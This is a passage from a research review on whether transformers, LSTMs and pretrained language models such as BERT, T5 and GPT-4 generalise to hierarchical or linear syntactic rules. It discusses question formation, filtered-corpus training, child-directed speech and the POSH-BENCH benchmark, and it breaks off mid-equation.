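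Ahuja and colleagues also repeated the experiment with different numbers of heads. With 4 or 16 per layer, both subnetworks again appeared early and persisted. With one head per layer, pruning usually found neither, although the full networks averaged about 70% on the withheld questions, compared with 60% for those with four heads. They do not explain this. Pruning may be too coarse here, because it can only keep or remove whole heads, and six heads allow only 64 subnetworks. Both rules could be present but share heads, which would prevent pruning from separating them.

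The two subnetworks needn't be separate mechanisms, even with more heads. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) tested that idea on a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the task on which BERT had relied on shared words. They made twelve subnetworks by pruning half of the model with different seeds, each time trying to preserve its behaviour on ordinary examples. The subnetworks' accuracy on these examples was within three percentage points of the full model's, but on one kind of misleading example it ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%.

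Nine attention heads appeared in all of these subnetworks and in smaller ones that relied entirely on shortcuts. Four of the nine attend to words that occur in both sentences. Removing all nine made the model much worse on misleading examples, whereas it should have helped if they belonged to a rival mechanism. The model also needed more heads as it learned to handle such examples during fine-tuning, although switching to a separate, more compact mechanism would have reduced the number. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that later heads build on the simple features that the first ones compute.

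BERT had extensive pretraining and the question-forming transformers had none, so the two may well differ. But the pruning results on questions are also compatible with the two rules sharing parts of the network. They show that, for each rule, some subset of attention heads produces it, but not that two independent mechanisms compete.

### Predicting the rule from attention

Pruning towards a rule requires examples on which the rules disagree. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's attention on familiar data is enough to predict which rule it will apply to new data. They trained 270 small transformers, each with one to three layers, to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, strings labelled "true" had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested, while strings labelled "false"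 met neither condition. A network could therefore label them correctly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers but incorrect nesting.

All the networks got at least 99% of familiar strings right, but they differed greatly on the test strings. Sixty-six of them, mostly with one layer, consistently followed the counting rule, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Networks with two layers were more likely to use nesting than those with one or three, similar to the pattern Murty and colleagues found. Eighteen one-layer networks instead judged the test strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, where it would give many wrong answers. The rule may be left over from an early stage of training.

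A single random seed usually determines both the initial weights and the order of the training examples. In these experiments, Li and colleagues varied the two independently and found that they had about the same influence. Changing either one could alter accuracy on the test strings by more than 90 percentage points.

To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that track nesting. A string breaks the nesting rule at any position where, counting from the left, there have been more closing brackets than opening ones. They call a head hierarchical if its attention separates these positions from the others in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the test strings, but 32% of the networks that followed the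 rule had no such head.

They also tested the predictions on networks that had not been used to develop them. The scores below give the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is chance. Weight decay is a training setting that pulls weights towards zero.

| Basis for the prediction | Familiar training settings | New combination of depth and weight decay |
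|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar networks are available for comparison, the training settings alone predict the rule better than attention does. Attention becomes useful when the settings are new. The general statistics, which don't refer to nesting, predict the rule as well as the hierarchical heads do, so the prediction doesn't require understanding what those heads do.

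Li and colleagues then studied question formation in 79 language models with the same design and training settings. They looked for a head in the first three layers that attends strongly to the main auxiliary just before the question begins. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% were hierarchical, meaning that they mostly fronted the main auxiliary on the withheld questions. Of all the hierarchical models, 85% had the head. These figures imply that 53 of the 79 models were hierarchical. Predicting from the head would therefore be right 72% of the time, compared with 67% for calling every model hierarchical. The link is statistically reliable, but knowing whether a model has the head only slightly improves a prediction about that model.

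The head is also harder to interpret than the ones for brackets. In familiar questions, the main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary, so a head that just finds the first auxiliary would have the same attention pattern. The pattern on these questions therefore can't show that the head is following structure.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict, by making attention uniform across positions. For brackets, the result depended on the type of head. Some heads always attend more to the positions that break the nesting rule, and networks with these heads followed the rule less after the change. Other heads switch between the two kinds of position depending on how the string ends. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the change, so the heads had been reducing the behaviour that their presence predicts.

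In question formation, flattening the attention of the relevant heads changed accuracy on the withheld questions by less than one percentage point on average, and all 59 models still got every familiar question right. Other heads may have compensated, so this doesn't prove that the heads play no role. In the bracket networks, the same intervention often had large effects on the test strings but lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so testing only on familiar strings would have made the heads seem unimportant.

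## Pretrained and prompted models on structural rules

Most of the networks in the rewriting experiments learned English only from generated sentences. A pretrained model has already been trained on millions or billions of words of ordinary text before it is given the same ambiguous task, and that training may have biased it toward rules about phrases. MSGS offers limited evidence on this, because few of its tasks contrast a rule about clause structure with a rule about word order.

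### BERT on four classification tasks

In *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, Warstadt and Bowman (2020) fine-tuned the large version of BERT on four tasks. In three, BERT had to separate acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. In the fourth, the label depended on whether the verb in a relative clause was in the past tense. Each task had 10,000 training sentences that fit both a hierarchical rule and a linear one.

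| Task | Training pair, with labels | Test pair, with labels | Linear rule that fits the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1: Has the man who is going seen the cat? / 0: Is the man who going has seen the cat? | 1: Has the man seen the cat who is going? / 0: Is the man has seen the cat who going? | The last auxiliary moves to the front |
| Reflexives | 1: The boy that loves himself talks to ladies. / 0: The boy that loves themselves talks to ladies. | 1: The boy that loves ladies talks to himself. / 0: The boy that loves ladies talks to themselves. | A matching noun comes before the pronoun |
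| "Any" | 1: Kids who saw the cats won't get any dogs. / 0: Kids who saw any cats won't get the dogs. | 1: Kids who won't see any cats get the dogs. / 0: Kids who won't see the cats get any dogs. | A negation comes before "any" |
| Tense | 1: The critic who sang arias praised a lady. / 0: The critic who sings arias praised a lady. | 1: The critic praised a lady who sang arias. / 0: The critic praised a lady who sings arias. | The first verb is in the past tense |

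Warstadt and Bowman ran each task with 20 random seeds. They counted a test pair as correct only if both sentences received the hierarchical label, so guessing would score 25%. On questions, all 20 runs scored above 99%. The median was also above 99% on tense and above 92% on reflexives, although some reflexive runs got only about half the pairs right. On "any", the median was close to zero.

It is unclear whether the failure on "any" reflects a preference for word order. The six of 20 runs that sorted the test sentences consistently did so by whether "any" came near the end. In these sentences, "any" comes near the end exactly when it is in the main clause, so these runs may have learned a structural rule, though not the one English uses. People also make mistakes with such sentences. For example, "Kids who won't see the cats get any dogs" can seem acceptable at first.

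The three successes are open to doubt too. BERT may have learned during pretraining which questions and reflexives are acceptable, in which case those tasks did not require it to choose a rule. Warstadt and Bowman included the tense task, whose labels are arbitrary, to avoid this problem. But the main verb is in the past tense in all four of their example sentences for that task, so a classifier could label them correctly by checking for any present-tense verb. In the reflexive examples, the pronoun should always match the first noun. In the question examples, "who going" appears in both unacceptable sentences but neither acceptable one.

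Warstadt and Bowman acknowledge that other surface rules could explain their results. They suppose that such a rule is equally likely to label a test pair in any of the four possible ways. The probability of matching the hierarchical labels by accident on at least three of four tasks is then

$$4\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right) + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^4 = \tfrac{13}{256} \approx 0.05$$

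This is not very reassuring, because a suitable surface rule is easy to find for each of the three tasks. The experiment also lacks a comparison with an untrained BERT. Warstadt and Bowman instead point to the 2018 rewriting experiment, where most designs tended to follow the linear rule.

### T5 and BART on rewriting tasks

A model that has to write out the question gets less help from odd word pairs such as "who going". In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T5 and BART on question formation and passivisation. Both models are encoder-decoder transformers that learn by repairing damaged text. T5 fills in the missing stretches, while BART reproduces the whole passage. The multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART, also did the tasks in German.

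The design followed the 2020 datasets, but the English questions used "has" and "have", and exactly one of the two auxiliaries in each test sentence was negative. In German, the negation does not move with the verb, so the two verbs in the German sentences were forms of "können" (can) and "haben" (have).

The table gives first-word accuracy for questions and, for passives, the share of outputs in which the model moved the right noun to the front. The pretrained models' figures are averages over the course of fine-tuning.

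| Model | English questions | English passives | German questions | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no pretraining | 11% | 5% | 33% | 44% |
| Small transformer, no pretraining | 7% | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | 100% | – | – |
| BART | 96% | 100% | – | – |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| mBART | 59% | 80% | 82% | 98% |
| mT5 with random weights (highest score reached) | 50% | 25% | 44% | 50% |

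The difference between pretrained networks and those without pretraining is large even when the whole sentence is scored instead of one word. T5 and mT5 usually got the whole sentence right on every task except German passives, whereas the networks without pretraining almost never did. DuSell and Cotterell later left German passives out of their main results because the task had design problems. BART and mBART made more mistakes outside the single scored word. mBART's score on English questions also varied widely during fine-tuning, averaging 59% but peaking above 90%.

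T5 and its relatives are much bigger than the networks without pretraining, so Mueller and colleagues also trained them from random weights for up to 500 passes over the data. These models never fronted the right auxiliary more than half the time, but they didn't follow the linear rule consistently either. A model of that size may need far more than 100,000 examples to learn any rule. The control shows that size alone doesn't explain the pretrained models' results, at least with this amount of data, but it doesn't show which rule the architecture would learn with more.

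### Knowing English or preferring structure

T5 had been pretrained on text that included English questions before it was given the ambiguous examples. It may have produced the correct questions because they resembled sentences in that text, not because it has a general bias towards hierarchical rules.

Mueller and colleagues looked for the most direct kind of help, a statement next to the matching question, in a sample of 118.3 million English sentences from mT5's pretraining text. They found 13 such pairs with at least two auxiliaries, and the linear rule gave the right answer for all 13. A pair of this kind therefore turns up about once in nine million sentences. About 0.45% of sentences had an auxiliary and a relative clause on the subject. If the two properties are independent, mT5 met roughly two deciding pairs among 3.8 billion English sentences:

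$$3.78 \times 10^9 \times (1.1 \times 10^{-7}) \times (4.5 \times 10^{-3}) \approx 2$$

But a model can learn from a question without the statement. "Has the company that hasn't paid been reported?" is direct positive evidence by itself, and the search didn't count such questions. Mueller and colleagues accept that the pretrained models had probably met the sentence structures in the generalisation set. Their result is therefore good evidence that a model can learn the structure of English questions from text, but weaker evidence that it acquires a preference it would apply to new structures.

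A test across languages bears more directly on the second claim. Mueller and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 to form English questions and only to copy German sentences. When they then tested it on forming German questions, it did so correctly when the object had a relative clause. When the subject had one, it almost always fronted the right verb but almost never deleted that verb from its old position. On passives, it applied the English steps to German words, moving the right noun but leaving the German case endings and verb order wrong. It had apparently learned a procedure that operates on phrases, and could find the corresponding phrases in German. Its pretraining data also included a great deal of German.

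Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, removed that advantage. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 50 million tokens of Wikipedia in a first language, then on the same amount of English. They removed English sentences that were deeply nested or had a noun between subject and verb, so the remaining text was consistent with both agreement with the subject and agreement with the nearest noun. Half the models had a first-language corpus filtered the same way. The other half had one in which 50% of the sentences contained structural evidence. The scores are for English minimal pairs testing agreement, where guessing gives 50%.

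| First language | No structural evidence | With structural evidence | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0 | 61.5 | 5.5 |
| German | 52.8 | 54.5 | 1.7 |
| Russian | 51.1 | 52.1 | 1.0 |
| Japanese | 51.2 | 51.8 | 0.5 |

Structural evidence in another language helped only slightly, and on a second, smaller set of naturally occurring pairs, German evidence lowered the score by 2.5 points. The gains also depended on shared vocabulary. When Yamaguchi and colleagues used English for both stages but gave every word a different code in the second stage, the benefit disappeared. If these models had learned that languages have hierarchical rules, changing the codes shouldn't have mattered so much.

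That is limited evidence against a general structural bias. The models scored only 61.5% even with English throughout, so they had little to transfer. mT5 was trained on far more text, in many languages at once.

### Depth, width and the kind of text

In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) asked which features of a pretrained model make it generalise hierarchically. They fine-tuned versions of T5 that other researchers had pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text. The standard version has 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, and most of the others differ from it in one dimension.

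Larger models tended to do better, but not reliably. The rank correlation between parameter count and full-sentence accuracy was 0.51 on questions and 0.75 on passives. How the parameters were distributed mattered more than how many there were. When Mueller and Linzen fitted a line to accuracy against parameter count, the slope was 0.70 for models that differed in the number of layers, 0.25 for those that differed in the width of the feedforward step (which processes each word separately), and 0.13 for those that differed in embedding size. A model with four layers in each half has more parameters than a 12-layer model with a third of its embedding size, but it did about as well as the deeper model on questions and much worse on passives.

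Mueller and Linzen then pretrained their own models on two small corpora, 5 million words of speech to children and 10 million words of Wikipedia. They pretrained each design once and fine-tuned it with five random seeds. The table gives average first-word accuracy on the withheld questions.

| Layers in each half | Embedding size | Speech to children (5M words) | Wikipedia (10M words) |
|---|---|---|---|
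| 2 | 512 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 512 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 512 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 512 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 384 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 768 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 0.57 | 0.26 |

Depth seems to have less of an advantage over width here. On Wikipedia, going from two layers to eight raised accuracy by 38 points, while doubling the embedding size from 256 to 512 (and widening other parts along with it) raised it by 39. Adding layers beyond eight hardly helped. Murty and colleagues also found that intermediate depths worked best in small networks without pretraining, so very deep models may need to train on a lot of text before the extra layers help.

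Every design did better when trained on speech to children than on twice as many words of Wikipedia. In tests with larger corpora, to front the main auxiliary in more than half of the questions, models needed about 100 million words of general web text or Simple English Wikipedia, but a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. Mueller and Linzen conclude that models learn a structural preference from simpler language with a tenth of the data or less.

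The factor of ten is less certain than the ranking. Mueller and Linzen pretrained on every corpus for 130,000 steps because that length gave the best results with speech to children. A model therefore made far more passes over the 5 million words of speech than over 100 million words of anything else. This may explain why the same design scored 0.46 with 10 million words of Wikipedia but only 0.27 with 100 million. The billion-word models, which did better, trained on batches eight times as large.

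Simplicity may not explain the ranking either, because adults ask small children a lot of questions. In the recordings of Nina that Legate and Yang counted, questions made up 44% of the sentences, a far higher share than in any encyclopedia. Pretraining on such speech therefore gives a model many more examples of the kind of sentence tested here. On passives, where those examples wouldn't help, accuracy was 0.99 after pretraining on speech to children and 0.98 after pretraining on 100 million words of Wikipedia.

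Adding the 5 million words of speech to the larger corpora didn't help. Accuracy on questions fell from 0.27 to 0.20 for Wikipedia and from 0.67 to 0.60 for web text, but Mueller and Linzen don't consider these changes significant. They suggest training on the speech first and the other text afterwards, but didn't try it.

### Rules learned from examples in a prompt

Large models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, through in-context learning. This leaves the rule even less certain than fine-tuning does, because a handful of examples can't exclude many alternative rules.

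Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave ten models eight ambiguous examples of question formation or tense reinflection, followed by a new sentence. They tested the models on 100 ordinary and 100 disambiguating sentences per task. The models came from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Llama 2 families, all since superseded.

Of the ten models, all but GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the tasks, as their high scores on ordinary sentences show. These eight models' scores on disambiguating sentences varied widely, and size explained little of the variation. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, did better than PaLM, with 540 billion. CodeLlama, a 34-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 with extra training on code, did better than Llama 2 on questions and about as well on reinflection.

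Mueller and colleagues conclude that training on code helps, perhaps because programs are full of nested structures and long-distance dependencies. Their comparison of CodeLlama with Llama 2 is confounded, because CodeLlama had also been trained to follow instructions and Llama 2 was run in a compressed form to fit on one processor. Among the GPT-3.5 models, code-davinci-002 scored best, but text-davinci-002 is a fine-tuned version of it and had the same code in its pretraining, so its lower score must come from the fine-tuning. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, did even worse on disambiguating sentences but matched the others on ordinary ones. Mueller and colleagues describe this last effect as preliminary.

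The wrong answers on questions mostly followed neither intended rule. The models tended to front whichever auxiliary wasn't negated. From "The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak", they would produce a question beginning with "Has". Half the verbs in the examples were negative, so the prompt didn't favour this choice. Questions probably just start with "has" more often than "hasn't" in ordinary text. Since the main auxiliary was negative in about half the test sentences, a model that always fronted the non-negated auxiliary would score around 50% and appear to have no preference between the hierarchical and linear rules. On reinflection, the errors did follow the linear rule, with verbs agreeing with the nearest noun, but every model gave the hierarchical answer more often than not.

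Mueller and colleagues also tried prompts that worked through each example, either in words or as a short Python program, before giving the answer. On questions, this tended to raise accuracy on ordinary sentences but not on disambiguating ones. The two best models, code-davinci-002 and GPT-4, each reached 97% with the program version. But the program's variables had names like "main_auxiliary", which is a strong hint about what to look for. When the names were replaced with made-up words, code-davinci-002 fell to 76% and GPT-4 only to 96%. GPT-4's result is therefore harder to attribute to the hint, though it may still reflect familiarity with English questions more than a preference between rules.

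The same models did worse when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Given eight ordinary examples, most handled misleading pairs that only shared words. They often failed when the second sentence was a clause of the first, as with "If the artist slept, the doctor ran" and "The artist slept". GPT-4 got 49% of these right and PaLM 27%. The shortcut here is to assume that any clause of a true sentence is also true. It doesn't depend on word order, so a model can identify the clause correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

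*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of ambiguous prompt to study a wider range of preferences in two GPT-3 models. Each prompt contained 16 labelled texts in which a standard property, such as whether a review is positive, always coincided with another, such as its length, its final punctuation mark or the word "food". When sentiment was one of the two properties, both models strongly preferred it. For pairs of sentences, the original GPT-3 usually relied on surface properties. When the choice was between entailment (whether one sentence follows from the other) and shared words, it relied on shared words 70% of the time, compared with 39% for text-davinci-002, which had further training on instructions.

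When Si and colleagues replaced half the examples with disambiguating ones, the share of answers that followed the intended property rose by only 9 to 21 points on average. More descriptive labels sometimes worked better than the extra evidence. They suggest that a prompted model partly recognises a task it already knows instead of working out a rule from the examples. Their experiment doesn't set syntax against word order, but the same may be true in experiments that do, because turning statements into questions is a very familiar task.

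### Tests on later models

More recent work has mostly tested what models know about structure, using examples or instructions that fit only one rule. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, Johnsen (2025) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3 405B to rate sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4 rated all the English questions as expected, with high scores for "Will the boy who is crying go outside?" and low ones for "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?" The second sentence keeps both original auxiliaries and adds a third, which the linear rule wouldn't do, so a model could reject it without knowing which auxiliary should move. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) raises a more general doubt, that there is no particular reason to think a prompt gives access to whatever notion of correctness a model has.

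Agreement across nested clauses is a harder test. The review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a smaller and a larger model two examples of the task. The smaller model did at least as well as people, and the larger one outperformed them on almost all the structures. Both models improved when given eight examples. People in the earlier experiments had received more instruction than the two-example prompt contained, so the comparison didn't favour the models.

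Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, compared how well models learn hierarchical and linear rules from a prompt. They tested six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt had ten labelled sentences from a single grammar. Some grammars were ordinary English, Italian or Japanese patterns. Others depended on word position. For example, one put "doesn't" in a fixed position, so "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" was correct. In English and Italian, the models judged the ordinary grammars more accurately, and the gap was wider for larger models.

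This appears to contradict *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), which argues that such models readily learn linear regularities and learn impossible languages as well as possible ones. But the ordinary grammars were also the familiar ones. A model can reject "a woman reads chapter a" just by detecting the odd ending, whereas under the positional grammars it must accept strings that look like broken English.

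Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried to separate structure from familiarity by finding the 1% of neurons in the models that mattered most for each grammar. The sets for different ordinary grammars overlapped much more with each other than with the sets for positional grammars. Disabling either group of neurons did the most harm to judgements of the corresponding type of grammar. The neurons for ordinary grammars also affected judgements when made-up words replaced the real vocabulary, so they don't respond only to familiar words. They could still be responding to familiar word order, since the made-up sentences kept the patterns of real languages.

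## Learning from the text a child could hear

Models such as T5 and GPT-4 trained on far more English than a child hears, and that text probably included questions of the kind the tests use. Their success therefore can't show whether a learner could succeed with only a child's input, or without those questions. To find out, researchers have trained models from scratch, choosing how much text to use, where it comes from and which sentences to leave out.

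### Removing the deciding sentences

In a filtered-corpus test, the researcher uses a rule to find and delete every sentence with a certain construction from a natural corpus, then trains a new model on the rest. The researcher then tests whether the model prefers the grammatical version in minimal pairs that contain the missing construction. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a model trained without sentences whose subject has a prepositional phrase. If the model still gives "The walrus by the yaks sings" a higher probability than "The walrus by the yaks sing", it must have learned to do so from other kinds of sentence.

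Those other sentences are indirect evidence, which *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) describes as data from which a learner has to infer what is grammatical. In the 2023 talk, Warstadt outlines a filtered-corpus experiment on auxiliary fronting, meant to test whether direct evidence changes what a model learns and whether indirect evidence alone is enough. These are separate questions because a model could succeed without direct evidence and still do better with it.

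Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, tested LSTMs and transformers this way. The transformers were better at predicting text, but both did equally well on the minimal pairs, and filtering lowered their accuracy only slightly. The training text was Wikipedia, though, where sentences average about 25 words, compared with five in transcripts of Americans talking to children. Wikipedia may contain a lot of indirect evidence that children rarely get.

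### Questions after 8.5 million words of child-directed speech

*How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) used those transcripts instead. They come from CHILDES, a database of conversations with children, and the researchers removed only the children's own words. They left in the deciding sentences because these are already so rare in this speech. They then trained ten LSTMs and ten transformers on a training set of 8.5 million words. Both types of model predicted held-out speech better than a strong statistical baseline, so they had learned the ordinary patterns of the corpus.

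The networks then had to choose among six questions made from "The dog who has seen a boy did try." The six differ in which auxiliary is at the front and which is missing from its original place.

| Fronted | Missing from its old place | Question |
|---|---|---|
| First | First (the linear rule) | Has the dog who seen a boy did try? |
| First | Main | Has the dog who has seen a boy try? |
| First | None | Has the dog who has seen a boy did try? |
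| Main | First | Did the dog who seen a boy did try? |
| Main | Main (the hierarchical rule) | Did the dog who has seen a boy try? |
| Main | None | Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? |

The correct question was the second-rarest choice. Together, the correct question and the version that fronts the main auxiliary without deleting anything, a mistake children often make, made up 26% of choices for LSTMs and 27% for transformers. Choosing at random would give 33%.

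The networks favoured "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which the linear rule doesn't produce either. Any few consecutive words of it sound fine, and the error appears only when the first "has" is matched with "try" at the end. The question also repeats "has", and a repeated auxiliary might be easy for a network to predict. The result clearly shows that the networks lacked the hierarchical rule, but it's weaker evidence that they had the linear one.

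In another experiment, Yedetore and colleagues took 10,870 yes/no questions from CHILDES, paired each with the corresponding statement, and trained networks to predict both, word by word. This is the language modelling objective that had worked best for Ahuja and colleagues. On held-out questions from the corpus, the networks chose the right first word nearly every time. On statements for which the two rules produce different questions, the networks fronted the first auxiliary more often than the main one. Pretraining on the whole corpus made LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and transformers less hierarchical.

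Here too, the training objective wasn't enough by itself. The work of Qin and colleagues suggests a reason. Their networks needed many sentences with a clause inside the subject, and a corpus of five-word sentences can't contain many of those.

The networks' choices also depended on which auxiliaries were in the statement. For some pairs, they fronted whichever came first. For others, they fronted the same auxiliary wherever it stood, or a word that wasn't in the statement. A single score for "linear" behaviour averages over these differences.

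Yedetore and colleagues think their results favour the view that learners need a hierarchical bias. They argue that LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose learners of text available, so these networks should have found the evidence in children's input if it were clear. But they accept that some other general learner might succeed. Their corpus is also near the low end of the 10 to 33 million words that American children hear by age three, and it has no intonation, sights or meanings. The lack of meanings looks serious, given how much Yedetore and Kim's networks later gained from logical formulas.

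### POSH-BENCH

POSH-BENCH, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2026, combines filtering with more varied training text. Its corpora have 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. In the three smaller ones, about three-quarters of the text is transcribed speech, including CHILDES, film subtitles and adult conversation, and the rest is simple writing such as children's stories.

The 10M-, 30M- and 50M-word corpora each come in two versions. To make the filtered version, Yang and colleagues deleted every question with a relative clause on its subject, about 0.22% of sentences. They also deleted every sentence in which at least two nouns or pronouns come before a reflexive such as "herself", another 0.067%. In the other version, they put such sentences back at their natural rate while keeping the number of sentences the same. They checked 1,000 suspicious sentences of each kind in the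 filtered text and found no questions, and six sentences with reflexives, that could decide between a hierarchical and a linear rule. The 100M-word corpus is unfiltered.

The test has 500 minimal pairs in each of nine subcategories, grouped under four phenomena that linguists have used to argue for innate grammar.

| Phenomenon | Subcategory | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Subject relative | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
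| Questions | Object relative | Will the man who the boy did see leave? | Did the man who the boy see will leave? |
| Questions | Reduced relative | Can the man the boy did see explain? | Did the man the boy see can explain? |
| Islands | Complex noun phrase | What did Ruth who helped the girl like? | What did Ruth who helped like the girl? |
| Islands | Wh-clause | What did the girl see that he likes? | What did the girl see whether he likes? |
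| Islands | Adjunct | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | Locality | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| Binding | C-command | The boy said the girl's dad likes himself. | The boy said the girl's dad likes herself. |
| "Wanna" | "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word can't move out of. Binding concerns which noun a reflexive refers to. The noun has to be in the same clause as the reflexive (locality) and can't be inside another phrase, as "the girl" is in "the girl's dad" (c-command). "Wanna" can't replace "want to" in "Who do you want to laugh?", because the question is about who will do the laughing.

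The table shows average accuracy for transformers over three seeds. Random guessing would score 50%. The models are the same size as GPT-2 or smaller. The last column shows GPT-2 itself, OpenAI's 2019 model, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

| Training text | Questions | Islands | Binding | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10M, filtered | 55.7 | 68.2 | 52.8 | 77.7 |
| 10M, with direct evidence | 55.0 | 67.9 | 53.4 | 64.9 |
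| 30M, filtered | 54.7 | 72.0 | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| 30M, with direct evidence | 53.3 | 78.9 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| 50M, filtered | 53.8 | 72.2 | 65.1 | 84.9 |
| 50M, with direct evidence | 54.1 | 76.2 | 62.1 | 75.2 |
| 100M, unfiltered | 51.9 | 81.5 | 73.1 | 92.1 |
| GPT-2 | 78.7 | 95.1 | 77.5 | 43.6 |

GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on all nine subcategories. Yang and colleagues prompted it to say which sentence was grammatical, so its scores aren't quite comparable with the others, which come from probabilities.

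All four filtered averages at 10M words are significantly above 50%, and Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can extract structure from indirect evidence alone. That conclusion seems too strong for questions. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, scored between 57% and 61% on questions after training on the filtered corpora, higher than the transformer each time. Four words are too few to connect the fronted auxiliary with the main verb. So the transformer's score of 55.7% doesn't require any knowledge of structure, and more text didn't raise it. LSTMs fell from 53.4% at 10M words to 45.1% at 100M, slightly towards the linear rule.

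Performance on islands and binding improves with data, but unevenly. At 100M words, transformers scored 94% on adjunct islands and 65% on complex noun phrases. On binding, they scored 91% on locality but only 55% on c-command. A linear rule that matches the reflexive to the nearest noun would produce a similar gap. It gets the locality example "The boy said the girl likes herself" right. On c-command, it gets "the girl's dad likes himself" right but fails on sentences such as "The woman said that the man who helped the girl likes himself". If these two c-command patterns are equally common, the rule would score 50% on c-command.

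The "wanna" scores probably reflect vocabulary more than structure. Only 0.011% of sentences in Yang and colleagues' 100M-word Wikipedia corpus contain the word, and a transformer trained on 10M words of Wikipedia scored 26%.

Direct evidence had no consistent effect. Transformers did slightly better on questions when trained without it, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the complexity of the deleted sentences. Removing them may have made the rest easier to learn from. But a model that scores close to chance either way hasn't learned enough for the comparison to mean much. The islands and "wanna" pairs can't show whether direct evidence matters either, because there was no direct evidence about them for the filter to remove.

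Yang and colleagues also compare the models with children, who reach about 80% on questions and 89% on binding by around age six. The younger children in Crain and Nakayama's experiment got only 38% of questions right, which is lower than the transformers' score, but they had to produce a whole question, and none of their mistakes followed the linear rule. In POSH-BENCH, every wrong answer on questions means the model preferred the sentence that follows the linear rule.

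### Adding a bias by design

If the data don't lead a transformer to the hierarchical rule, a built-in bias might. Yang and colleagues tried three on the filtered 10M-word corpus. Some models first trained for 2,000 steps on artificial strings of matching brackets, which give practice with nested patterns. Others were Tree-Planted Transformers, whose training pushes each word's attention towards words that are close to it in the sentence's parse. The last kind imitates a young child's short memory by reducing attention to distant words:

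$$\text{softmax}\left(q_i K^\top + r^t b_i\right)$$

Here $q_i K^\top$ contains the usual attention scores for word $i$, $b_i$ contains the negative of the distance to each earlier word, and $t$ counts passes through the data. Yang and colleagues set $r$ to 0.6. In the first pass, a word five places back loses 0.6 × 5 = 3 from its score, and by the tenth pass it loses only 0.03.

On BLiMP and two other broad tests of grammar, the Tree-Planted Transformer did best, followed by the short-memory models. On POSH-BENCH, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Parse information helped with questions and binding but not islands, while brackets combined with short memory helped with islands. Adding tree structure was therefore partly successful, which fits McCoy and colleagues' result with tree networks. But the parses came from an existing parser, which a child does not have.

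### What the indirect evidence is

Filtering shows that a model can learn without certain sentences, but not which of the remaining sentences it learns from. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for these sentences with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training sentence were missing. They used 15 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP and five transformers trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences.

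For each minimal pair, let $m$ be the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. The loss on the pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes $m$ into the range from 0 to 1, so the loss is large when the model prefers the wrong sentence. If $f$ is the average loss for a phenomenon, removing training sentence $i$ changes it by roughly

$$f(\hat{\theta}_{-i}) - f(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

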